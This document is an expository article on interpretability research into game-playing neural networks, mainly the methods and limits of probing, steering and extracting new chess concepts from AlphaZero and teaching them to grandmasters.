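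Even a concept that affects the output may not decide it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines which move Leela would choose after each layer by sending intermediate activations straight to the network's output stage. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. Look-ahead was still working in these "forgotten" puzzles. A probe could predict White's second move with up to 79% accuracy, and cutting the same attention entry lowered the right move's remaining probability.

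Most of the forgotten solutions were sacrifices, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Its late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect its own king and reduce the opponent's threats, as measured by Stockfish 8's formulas. To test whether this caution caused the forgetting, the researchers steered the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

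The caution is therefore a cause of the errors, though perhaps not the only one. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move in all of these positions. To explain a particular decision, researchers have to test the concept on that decision, because an average effect over many positions doesn't show whether the concept influenced that one.

### Plans in Sokoban

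In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small maze onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no tree search attached. They trained probes to predict from the network's activations which direction the player would next enter each square from, and which way a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

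They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' vectors to the activations to try to make the network take the long one. At the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of attempts for the player's route and 80.6% for a box's route. Vectors from random probes worked in 27.8% and 4.1%. Adding a random probe's vector was sometimes enough to change the player's route, which is a good reason to insist on a baseline.

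Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. They measured both how well concepts could be read from the network and how much intervening on them changed its behaviour. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The "best case" column counts an intervention as successful if it could produce any of the possible alternatives, because some pushes would have made the level unsolvable and the network was harder to steer into those.

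| What the probe reads | Readability (F1) | Interventions that worked, on average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to be moved | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to be filled | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The player's direction and the next box are nearly as readable as the boxes' directions, but have far less effect. This may only mean that the researchers changed the wrong activations, not that the network hardly uses these concepts. A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) changed individual activations that they had identified as storing routes, instead of pushing along a probe's direction. The best-case figure for the player's direction rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. It might have been higher if they had left out the moments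 when the player is pushing a box, because the player's route doesn't matter then. A strong effect is still good evidence that a network uses a concept.

### Do late layers become alien?

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* makes the boldest claim about what happens to human concepts deep in a network. It examines a 270-million-parameter transformer that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations. Without search, it reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess.

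The researchers probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 for six strategic concepts: knight outposts, control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, open files and diagonals, and pawn advances on each wing. Probe accuracy peaked early at about 85% and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 (50% is chance). They conclude that the layers that make the network strong drift toward "alien" representations. They based this only on how well the probes could read the concepts from the activations, and didn't change any activations to see what the network does with the concepts.

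A more ordinary explanation fits the decline at least as well. The network takes in a description of the board followed by one candidate move, and outputs a forecast of the win percentage after that move. Two of the three kinds of probe read only the activations at the move's position in the input. In the early layers, these activations must largely record which move it is. By the end, they need to hold only the forecast, not information about knight outposts. If the network has 16 layers, as Ruoss and colleagues report (the probing paper says 18), layer 15 would be the last or second to last. Cruz saw a similar drop in Leela, where future moves became much harder to read at the last layer, and attributed it to the output stage no longer needing them.

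The high scores in the early layers may have little to do with strategy. The labels come from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of positions with known best moves, grouped by theme. In the knight outposts theme, every answer is a knight move, according to the suite's compiler, swami, in *STS (v3.0)*. In the theme on control of the centre, no answer is a pawn move (Swaminathan, 2010). The network receives a move as a start square and an end square, and only knights move in an L shape. A probe could therefore recognise most "knight outpost" positions from the move the network chose, without any information about outposts. Such a probe would do well in early layers and badly in late ones, which is what the researchers observed. The paper doesn't report a probe trained on the chosen move alone, which would show how much of the 85% the move accounts for.

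The late layers might also hold the concepts in a form that a weighted sum can't read. The third probe, a small neural network that reads the whole input sequence, was meant to catch more complex patterns. Its accuracy fell with depth too, but that doesn't rule out a non-linear code, because the probe was a poor detector everywhere. It scored only 57% to 67% on ordinary chess, where the simpler probes scored 71% to 86%. Each position in the sequence has 1,024 activations, and the probe applies the same set of position weights to all of them, so it can't test for one feature on one square and a different feature on another.

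The small amount of data could also help explain the decline. The suite has only 100 positions per theme, a tiny fraction of what the AlphaZero probes had. This shortage can't produce the decline by itself, because the researchers used the same positions at every layer. But it could contribute if a concept depends on a few activations in early layers and hundreds in later ones, since a small sample is enough to find the concept in the early layers but not in the later ones.

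The paper's other main result is that the probes were less accurate in Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary chess and tested them on 240 Chess960 positions, 40 per concept. The abstract reports a 10–20% loss of accuracy, but the results section shows losses of 1.5 to 12 percentage points, averaging about 8. With so few positions, half of any single loss could be noise. But accuracy fell for all six concepts with all three probes, so some of the drop is probably real.

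But the drop is weak evidence that the network merely memorised patterns, because probes trained on Chess960 itself did no better overall than those trained on ordinary chess. If the network had separate, unrelated representations for the two games, the Chess960 probes should have done better, although their tiny training set put them at a disadvantage. The shortcut through the chosen move may also work less well in Chess960, where experts picked positions from real games to illustrate a concept.

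Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested behaviour instead of using probes. They trained a similar network of the same size and gave it starting positions from Chess960. It chose a legal move 96% of the time, although nothing restricted it to legal moves. Its move was Stockfish's first choice in 23% of these positions, against 56% on ordinary test positions, but it was among Stockfish's top ten in 89%, against 94%. The gap in first choices is partly because an opening position offers many moves of nearly equal quality. The network plays worse in unfamiliar set-ups, but it hasn't merely memorised familiar ones.

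On this evidence, "alien" is the wrong word for the late layers. The probes mostly covered the part of the network that turns a move into a forecast, and they detected less information about the board there. Leela's late layers also moved toward prioritising safety, a preference any chess teacher would recognise.

### The same concept at different depths

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, September 2026) offers further evidence that depth and human concepts are compatible. It examines Maia-3, a network trained to imitate human players. Maia-3 takes a rating as part of its input, so the same network, with all its parameters fixed, can be set to play like a beginner or a strong amateur.

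Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. Litman then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each head by its effect, and called the result the causal centre of mass. If heads in layer 2 had a total effect of 3 and heads in layer 5 a total effect of 1, the centre of mass would be (2 × 3 + 5 × 1)/4 = 2.75.

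The test moves were forks that attack the king and queen at once. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the centre of mass moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and a little over half a layer deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It moved deeper at each of the 18 steps. This is somewhat surprising, because a feature computed early is available to more of the later layers. The centre of mass for blunders also moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper, even though the network became less likely to play them, so growing confidence in a good move can't fully explain the shift.

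For knight forks, one head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating. As the rating rose, two deeper heads, in layers 5 and 7, became four to eight times as influential and ended up with 30% of the total effect. The layer 5 head links valuable pieces to the squares from which a knight could fork them, which is a familiar human chess concept. Maia-3 learned from human games, so its results are weak evidence about what AlphaZero's late layers contain. But they show that the layers a network relies on for a concept can change with its input, even when its parameters stay the same. A researcher who tests a concept at one layer and one setting could miss it at another.

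## How can a concept be extracted when nobody has a name for it?

A probe needs labelled positions, and nobody can label positions for a concept that nobody has described. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's choices in place of labels. When its search chose one line of play over another, they assumed that a concept explained the choice and looked for a direction in the activations that separated the two lines. This produced many candidate vectors, most of them useless, so they kept only those that helped to teach a weaker network and fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

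### Choosing the positions

In many chess positions the best move is obvious, and studying why AlphaZero plays it would reveal little. To find harder positions, Schut and colleagues compared the final network with a version saved after 512,000 training steps, which was 75 Elo points weaker. (The standard formula gives a player with a 75-point advantage an expected score of about 61%. The preprint gives 68%, which corresponds to a gap of about 130 points.) They had AlphaZero play 1,308 games from a range of openings, because it would otherwise repeat the same game. They then kept the 3,974 positions in which the two networks' policies favoured different moves.

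The difference between the two networks in these positions arose late in training, when AlphaZero was already very strong, but it may not reflect a new concept. Two versions of a network could choose different but equally good moves for no deeper reason, much as separate training runs settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez. The next step reduces this risk by using only lines that the search rates as clearly better or worse than each other.

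### Chosen and rejected lines

For each position, Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's tree search and took two rollouts from the same tree, the one the search preferred and one it had rated lower. According to the preprint's appendix, the two had to differ by at least 0.20 in estimated value, 10% in the number of visits, or both. A value gap of 0.20 is equivalent to ten more wins and ten fewer losses in a hundred games.

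In the queen retreat described earlier, the chosen rollout starts with Qc1 and a rejected one might start with Rxh5. The method compares the activations after the first move of each rollout, then after the second, and so on to a depth of five or ten. For the longer rollouts, it also uses rejected rollouts that branch off from the chosen one after a few moves. Each comparison rules out some vectors that would otherwise fit by chance.

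The researchers call a concept found this way dynamic because it has to hold over a sequence of positions. A static concept, such as "White has more space", can be found in one position. In their driving example, being on the highway is static and accelerating is dynamic. The term is slightly misleading, since the resulting vector still scores one position at a time. It can't represent a change directly, only something that is higher at every step of one line than of the other.

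AlphaZero might choose a line to increase something, such as piece activity, or to avoid something, such as losing a piece. Schut and colleagues cover the second case by reversing the inequality that the vector must satisfy. But this only flips the sign of every weight in the solution, so the calculation can't distinguish a plan to activate pieces from a plan to avoid passive ones.

### The smallest vector that fits

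At step t, the network produces activations z⁺(t) for the chosen line and z⁻(t) for the rejected one. Schut and colleagues look for the vector v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every step t

The constraint requires v to score the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step. Many vectors can usually do that, so the method picks the one with the smallest L1 norm, the sum of absolute weights that also kept the probes sparse. This is meant to leave out anything irrelevant to the concept. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

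Taken literally, though, the problem has a useless solution in which every weight is zero. Both lines then score 0 at every step, so the constraint holds, and no other vector has a norm as small. The preprint's appendix repeats the constraint in the same form and adds only that Schut and colleagues used a standard solver from the software package CVXPY. Their vectors can't all have been zero, because some ranked test positions in the wrong order and a zero vector produces only ties. The code must therefore have included something that the formula omits. The usual remedy is to require the chosen line to outscore the rejected one by a margin of at least 1. The size of the margin doesn't matter, since doubling it just doubles every weight.

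For example, suppose the margin is 1 and a layer has three neurons, the units whose outputs make up its activations. The chosen line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, 0, 1) at the first step and (0, 1, 2) at the second. The weights (a, b, c) must then satisfy 2a + c ≥ 1 and b + 2c ≥ 1. The third neuron is higher in the chosen line at both steps, so weight on it helps satisfy both constraints. Using only that neuron requires c = 1, for a norm of 1. But c = 0.5 satisfies the second constraint, and adding a = 0.25 satisfies the first. The solution is (0.25, 0, 0.5), with a norm of 0.75.

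This solution gives the second neuron zero weight. If the method minimised the sum of the squared weights instead, the answer would be about (0.29, 0.14, 0.43), which uses all three neurons. With the L1 norm, there is always a solution with no more non-zero weights than constraints. A vector from one pair of five-step rollouts could therefore use as few as five of the 16,384 neurons in layer 19.

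With so many neurons and so few constraints, some vector will nearly always fit the rollouts, even if AlphaZero's preference has no single reason behind it. A fit is therefore no evidence that a concept exists, and the evidence has to come from other positions.

The L1 norm also favours some kinds of concept over others. Each neuron in layer 19 belongs to one square, so a vector with only a few non-zero weights tends to pick out particular features on particular squares. An idea that applies anywhere on the board, such as placing a knight where no pawn can attack it, may need weights on dozens of squares, and the norm penalises each weight.

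A more serious worry is that an extracted vector may track only the expected result, not a new concept. AlphaZero's search rates the chosen lines more highly, so a direction that tracked the expected result would satisfy most of the constraints, at least when the method compares positions from one player's point of view. Layer 19 probably contains something close to such a direction, because it feeds directly into the value branch. The preprint doesn't compare the extracted vectors with a direction of this kind.

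### Tests on concepts that have names

Before using the method on unknown concepts, Schut and colleagues checked whether it could find known ones. For static concepts, they replaced the two rollouts with positions that have a property and positions that lack it. To test "has a queen", they took 100 positions from grandmaster games and made a second set by removing the queen. They then counted how often the vector ranked unseen pairs correctly, which a random vector would do about half the time.

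| Kind of concept | Correct rankings at layer 19 |
|---|---|
| Presence of a piece | 99% |
| Openings | 99–100% |
| Themes in the Strategic Test Suite | 92% |
| Terms in Stockfish's evaluation | 76% |

The first two results are unsurprising, since the input already shows which pieces are on the board and openings leave recognisable pawn structures. Scores for Stockfish's terms vary widely around their average. White's mobility scored 100%, while one term for Black's knights scored 0% at layer 19 and 90% two layers later. Guessing would give 50%, so 0% suggests faulty labels or tied values rather than a missing concept. Six endgame terms, three for queens and three for space, also have identical scores at every layer, which would be unlikely if their labels contained any information. The method may therefore be better than 76% suggests.

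The test on the Strategic Test Suite is the closest to how the method is used in practice, because its vectors came from AlphaZero's chosen and rejected rollouts in puzzles that share a theme. The vectors usually ranked the rollouts correctly in other puzzles with the same theme. Ten to 25 examples were enough to get close to full accuracy, which is useful if a new idea appears in only a few positions. But a vector that represented only how well the game was going would also pass this test. The result would be more convincing if the vector for open files worked on open-file puzzles and failed on the others.

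Schut and colleagues also tested whether the vectors could change AlphaZero's moves. They call this amplification, and it is a form of steering:

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

Here z is the original list of activations, z̃ is the altered list and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. α sets how far to move towards the concept, and β sets the concept vector's length relative to the activations. The paper's best β was 0.01. With α = 0.5, the network continues with its original activations halved, plus a concept vector 0.5% as long as the original activations. Even a vector this short adds about two-thirds of a typical activation to a single neuron if it has only one non-zero weight.

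Amplifying a theme's vector helped AlphaZero's policy find the right moves in puzzles with that theme, and the vectors that had ranked unseen positions best helped most. The formula also shrinks the original activations, which could change the move by itself. But it shrinks them by the same amount for good and bad vectors, so the shrinking can't explain why the better vectors helped more. Amplifying a vector too strongly lowered the score on validation puzzles, which in the policy branch was 59.4 with β = 0.01 and 40.3 with β = 2.

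This is good evidence that AlphaZero uses directions like these for familiar human themes. The researchers did not run the test on the concepts they later discovered, and relied on two filters for those instead.

### Can a weaker network learn it?

Schut and colleagues first filtered concepts for teachability. A concept that applies to only one position is of no use to a student, so they looked for prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector scores AlphaZero's chosen rollout above a rejected one at every step. They searched a sample of 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games and randomly split the prototypes they found into training and test sets.

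The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero. A network with random parameters wouldn't do, because a small set of prototypes can't teach the whole of chess. Instead, they took the latest saved version that agreed with the final network's favourite move in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. In the examples they published, this was the version after 16,000 training steps. They then trained it to lower this loss:

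loss = Σ KL(π_t(x), π_s(x))

The sum runs over the training prototypes x, and π_t and π_s are the teacher's and student's move probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the teacher gives two moves 80% and 20% and the student gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) = 0.83. If the student reaches 70% and 30%, the divergence falls to 0.03. The student receives only positions and AlphaZero's move probabilities. Its score is the share of unseen prototypes for which it picks the teacher's most probable move.

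Any lessons from AlphaZero might improve such a weak player, so as a control the researchers trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, with the same kind of move probabilities. The student trained on prototypes did much better on unseen prototypes, which suggests that the positions grouped by the vector had something useful in common.

But the student trained on prototypes also did better on random positions. Prototypes may teach better than ordinary positions, whatever concept they belong to. The preprint reports that prototype training helped more with the concept than with random positions, so not all of the gain was general. A stricter control would train the student on prototypes of a different concept that contain as many instructive moves.

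After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, the student did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. AlphaZero was also learning the rest of chess during those steps, so the comparison overstates the advantage of training on prototypes.

This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute this to how they chose the student, by requiring less than 20% agreement with the teacher. Not all of the removed concepts were ones that students had tried and failed to learn.

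The bigger limitation is that the student was weak. If it resembled the version from 16,000 steps whose games Kramnik studied, it still had to learn what the pieces are worth, which any club player knows. And because it was the latest version below the 20% limit, every later version found at least 20% of the moves. Some of what the student learned may therefore have been neither advanced nor discovered late in training.

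Passing the filter shows that a vector picks out something a network can learn from examples and apply to new ones. But the student had the same architecture as its teacher and had already gone through the early part of the same training. Grandmasters know far more chess than the student did, and they can't learn by adjusting millions of parameters. Only a test with people could show whether they can learn a concept, so the researchers went on to run one with grandmasters.

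### Is it missing from human games?

The second filter is novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from human games through AlphaZero's network. They put each group's activations into its own table, with one row per position, and calculated the table's rank, which is the number of independent directions its rows cover. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0) lie on one line, so their rank is 1. Adding the row (0, 1) raises the rank to 2.

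| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19, the last shared layer | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20, value branch | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21, value branch | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23, policy branch | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games cover at least 412 directions that human games don't. The raw inputs have almost equal rank, so by this measure the difference doesn't come from a greater variety of boards. The researchers treat rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, and searched for new concepts in layers 19 and 23 because the gap was largest there.

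They then gave each concept vector a novelty score. They found the main directions in each table, tried to rebuild the vector from the first k of them, and compared the errors:

novelty = min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

Here uᵢʰ and uᵢᵃ are the main directions in human and AlphaZero games, and β and γ are the weights that rebuild v most closely. (In the papers' notation, these directions come from the wrong matrix of the decomposition, but the intended calculation is clear.) Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and k is 1. If the main direction in human games is (1, 0), the closest reconstruction of v is (0.6, 0), with a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64. If the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1), the closest reconstruction is (0, 0.8), with a squared error of 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

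A concept passed the second filter if its score was positive for every value of k tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The score measures how AlphaZero's network represents human games, which is different from what humans understand. A trap that every grandmaster knows may never appear in grandmaster games, because nobody falls into it. A familiar idea can also be rare because players resign or agree to a draw before it matters. AlphaZero's games are longer than human ones, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, so they contain some positions that people seldom play out.

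The test is also biased towards finding novelty. The network trained on AlphaZero's games, so it probably represents them in more detail than human games. The candidate vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, so they should be easier to rebuild from similar data. Schut and colleagues could check this by extracting vectors from human games the same way and scoring them. The filter would be much more convincing if those vectors scored below zero, but would mean little if most of them also came out as "novel".

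The researchers preferred an imperfect numerical measure to expert judgement because any description of a new concept has to use existing words, so it tends to sound like something already known. The measure avoids that problem, but it can show only that a direction is more typical of AlphaZero's games, not that the idea is new to people.

### Connecting new concepts to old ones

The vectors that pass both filters still have no names. To get an idea of what they represent, Schut and colleagues measured how strongly each new and known concept was present in a set of positions and used regression to find which concepts predicted which others. One new concept, whose prototypes involve manoeuvres on both sides of the board, was most strongly linked to space and recapture. As a check, they taught students one concept, and the students improved more on concepts linked to it than on unlinked ones.

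These links only hint at what a concept means, because there are so many of them. Among 791 concepts, 29% of all possible links were statistically significant. The researchers had started with 1,371 concepts and dropped 580 whose scores were almost perfectly correlated with others. Some of that duplication must come from the human concepts, which include several versions of each Stockfish term. But duplication would also appear if many of the new vectors measured the same general thing, such as who is winning.

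### Learning a whole dictionary at once

Schut and colleagues solve a separate problem for each concept. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions together. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each dᵢ is a feature's direction, each fᵢ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training reduces the difference between x and the rebuilt version, plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ. The penalty makes most of the fᵢ zero for any given input. For example, if x is (3, 4), b is zero and the dictionary contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), a single feature with an activity of 5 rebuilds x exactly. Training requires no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature means.

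In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used board games to test how well this works. They trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on a small language model that had learned chess from the written moves of 16 million human games, and as many on an Othello model. Neither model received the board position as input, but some of the chess features detected a knight on f3, a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, or a move that answers a check by creating a pin.

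The researchers scored each autoencoder by how well its best features matched a list of known properties, and by how much of the board they could reconstruct from its features. Both scores count only features that people already recognise, so a feature for a new chess idea would add nothing to either and would look the same as a meaningless one. Many of the features did reflect superficial details of the text.

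Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, combined this approach with the chosen and rejected rollouts of Schut and colleagues. The network was Leela Chess Zero's. Each input joins the activations for the starting position to those for a later position, from either the chosen line or a rejected one. The autoencoder divides its dictionary into shared features, c, and distinguishing features, d, and its training includes this extra loss:

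‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The first term pushes the shared features to be equally active in both lines. The second term multiplies each distinguishing feature's activity in one line by its activity in the other (⊙ means entry by entry), so it is zero only if no distinguishing feature is active in both. In principle, the d features should then contain the reasons for preferring one line, without what the two positions have in common.

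In practice, the separation was poor. Poupart trained a linear probe to tell from the features whether a position came from the chosen line. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe scored 0.57 with the distinguishing features and 0.54 with the shared ones, which were supposed to contain no such information. Many features were also unusable: 153 of the shared ones were almost never active, and 119 of the distinguishing ones were active more than a tenth of the time. Poupart shows one feature that seems to be about protecting pieces and another about threats by rooks, but describes the examples as cherry-picked. Poupart did not test whether the concepts were new or could be taught, so the design is promising but the results give little evidence of new concepts.

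### Do single neurons have meanings?

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because they had largely given up on interpreting neurons one at a time. In the image classifier InceptionV1, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If AlphaZero does this, a vector that uses only five neurons could easily combine several concepts.

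In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata's view is that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer seemed to make sense, but Cammarata reports that 99–100% of them do after changes to the architecture, with the same training data and model size. In language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% have one main job.

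Other work supports parts of this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a language model's calculations in terms of neurons takes no more components than using a sparse autoencoder's features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a November post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it added the name "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

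Even a neuron that has a meaning may not be sufficient on its own. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer, and the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. For each word or word fragment, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

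Some researchers reject the broader claim. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Both can be right even if most neurons are readable, because knowing what each one does isn't enough to know how millions of them work together.

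These findings make the preference for sparse vectors in AlphaZero seem more reasonable than it did in 2023, but only by analogy. The language-model studies concern neurons inside a layer, whose outputs the layer adds to a running total. Layer 19's activations in AlphaZero are the running total itself, so several earlier layers may have contributed to each one. InceptionV1 is a closer comparison because it processes images in much the same way as AlphaZero processes a board.

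Someone with access to AlphaZero could test this directly by listing the few neurons with non-zero weights in each extracted concept and checking what activates them across thousands of games. If each neuron responded to one recognisable feature, the researchers could describe the concept as a combination of those features, and grandmasters could study that description along with the puzzles.

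## Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

Schut and colleagues had no such descriptions, so they taught the concepts through puzzles alone. Their four students, named in the preprint, were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already helped look for human concepts in AlphaZero. Hou is a former women's world champion, and Vachier-Lagrave is a former world champion in blitz, a fast form of chess. Gukesh won the main world title in 2024, a year after the preprint appeared, and became the youngest undisputed champion ever, according to ChessBase's *The young king faces his toughest challenge* (2026).

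The researchers wanted players of this strength because they suspected that only people at the limits of human chess knowledge could learn something beyond it.

### The experiment and its results

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, in three phases:

1. The player tried four puzzles for each concept and wrote down their reasoning. This gave a baseline score.
2. The player studied the same puzzles again, now with the lines AlphaZero had calculated.
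3. The player tried new puzzles for the same concepts, normally four for each.

The puzzles were prototypes of concepts that had passed the filters for teachability and novelty. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The researchers randomly assigned each puzzle to the first or third phase. They gave each player different concepts so that they could test as many as possible in the time available.

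The researchers never described the concepts to the players, or even told them which puzzles belonged together. A bad description could have misled them. The grandmasters had to work out for themselves what AlphaZero's solutions had in common.

Schut and colleagues published the scores by number, without saying which player was which:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change in percentage points |
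|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6%, which is one extra puzzle out of 16, but that player's third phase had only 15 puzzles.) All four players improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

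In one first-phase puzzle, the grandmaster used White's ninth move to develop a bishop to e3, a good central square (9.Be3). AlphaZero put it on g5 instead, where it attacks a knight. Black can chase the bishop away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. Each side has spent one extra move, so the position is the same as after 9.Be3, except that Black's pawn is now on h6.

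This small difference decides one of AlphaZero's side lines, which continues like this:

1. Black castles, which moves the king to g8, near the pawn on h6.
2. The players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there (11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4).
3. Black moves a knight from f6 to g4. This opens a diagonal for the bishop behind it, which now attacks White's queen.
4. White ignores the threat and takes the knight with the pawn on h3 (13.hxg4).
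5. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop (13...Bxd4 14.Bxd4).

White has given up a queen for a knight, a bishop and the pawn captured on d4, which is nine points for seven by the textbook count. Most players would reject such a trade without looking further.

In return, White gets chances against Black's king. White's bishop on d4 now controls the diagonal that runs to h8, the corner next to the king, and Black has lost the bishop that guarded those squares. White's h-pawn has also left its file, so a rook placed there can attack Black's pawn on h6, which a king on g8 doesn't protect. If the rook captures that pawn and Black doesn't respond, the rook can give checkmate on h8, protected by the bishop.

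Schut and colleagues say only that the pawn on h6 makes Black's king vulnerable, but the moves suggest that this is why. The researchers judge White to be better with the pawn on h6 and lost without it. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess website Lichess, compares the same two positions and gives the same assessments.

According to the post, 9.Bg5 also has a more ordinary benefit. After 9.Be3, Black can exchange a pair of knights, move the other knight to h5 and advance a pawn to f5, with a good position. If Black has already played ...h6, the advance to f5 is weaker, probably because no other pawn then protects the pawn on g6. A player could therefore choose 9.Bg5 for this familiar reason without seeing the queen sacrifice.

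Another puzzle for the same concept also begins with a quiet move, 21.Qd2. The grandmaster missed this move too, but afterwards explained that the queen protects a pawn, keeps a knight out of e4 and supports a later advance of the b-pawn. The advance looks reckless because White's own king stands behind that pawn. In AlphaZero's line, White plays it five moves later and lets Black's queen take the pawn with check. White then moves the king aside, brings the queen to the newly opened file and gives up a knight. White is better at the end of the line, which is 12 moves deep.

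Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the position of a piece. That could describe many good chess moves. They acknowledge that it may not be immediately clear what the examples have in common or why it amounts to a distinct concept. Still, this player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before teaching and two afterwards, and Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that people can learn it.

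### Could the improvement be luck?

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before teaching and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. If teaching had no effect and all the answers were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02, two-proportion test). This probability and the others below are recalculated from the published scores.

Answers from the same player aren't fully independent, since a strong player will tend to do well in every phase. But comparing each player only with their own baseline also gives a p-value of about 0.02. Schut and colleagues mention uneven puzzle difficulty as another possible explanation. They assigned puzzles to the phases at random, so the third phase was as likely to get harder puzzles as easier ones, and the p-value already accounts for the possibility that it got easier ones by chance.

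The result depends heavily on Grandmaster 1, who accounts for five of the 11 additional solutions. Without that player, p rises to about 0.14. Leaving out the person who improved most is a harsh test, but with only 12 puzzles in each phase, it's hard to tell whether Grandmaster 1 learned unusually well or had a bad first round.

The paper's statistics make the result look stronger than this. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error measures how much an average would typically vary by chance if the study were repeated. The average matches the 11 extra solutions over 13 concepts. But if the standard error describes the variation between concepts, it is too small to fit the published results.

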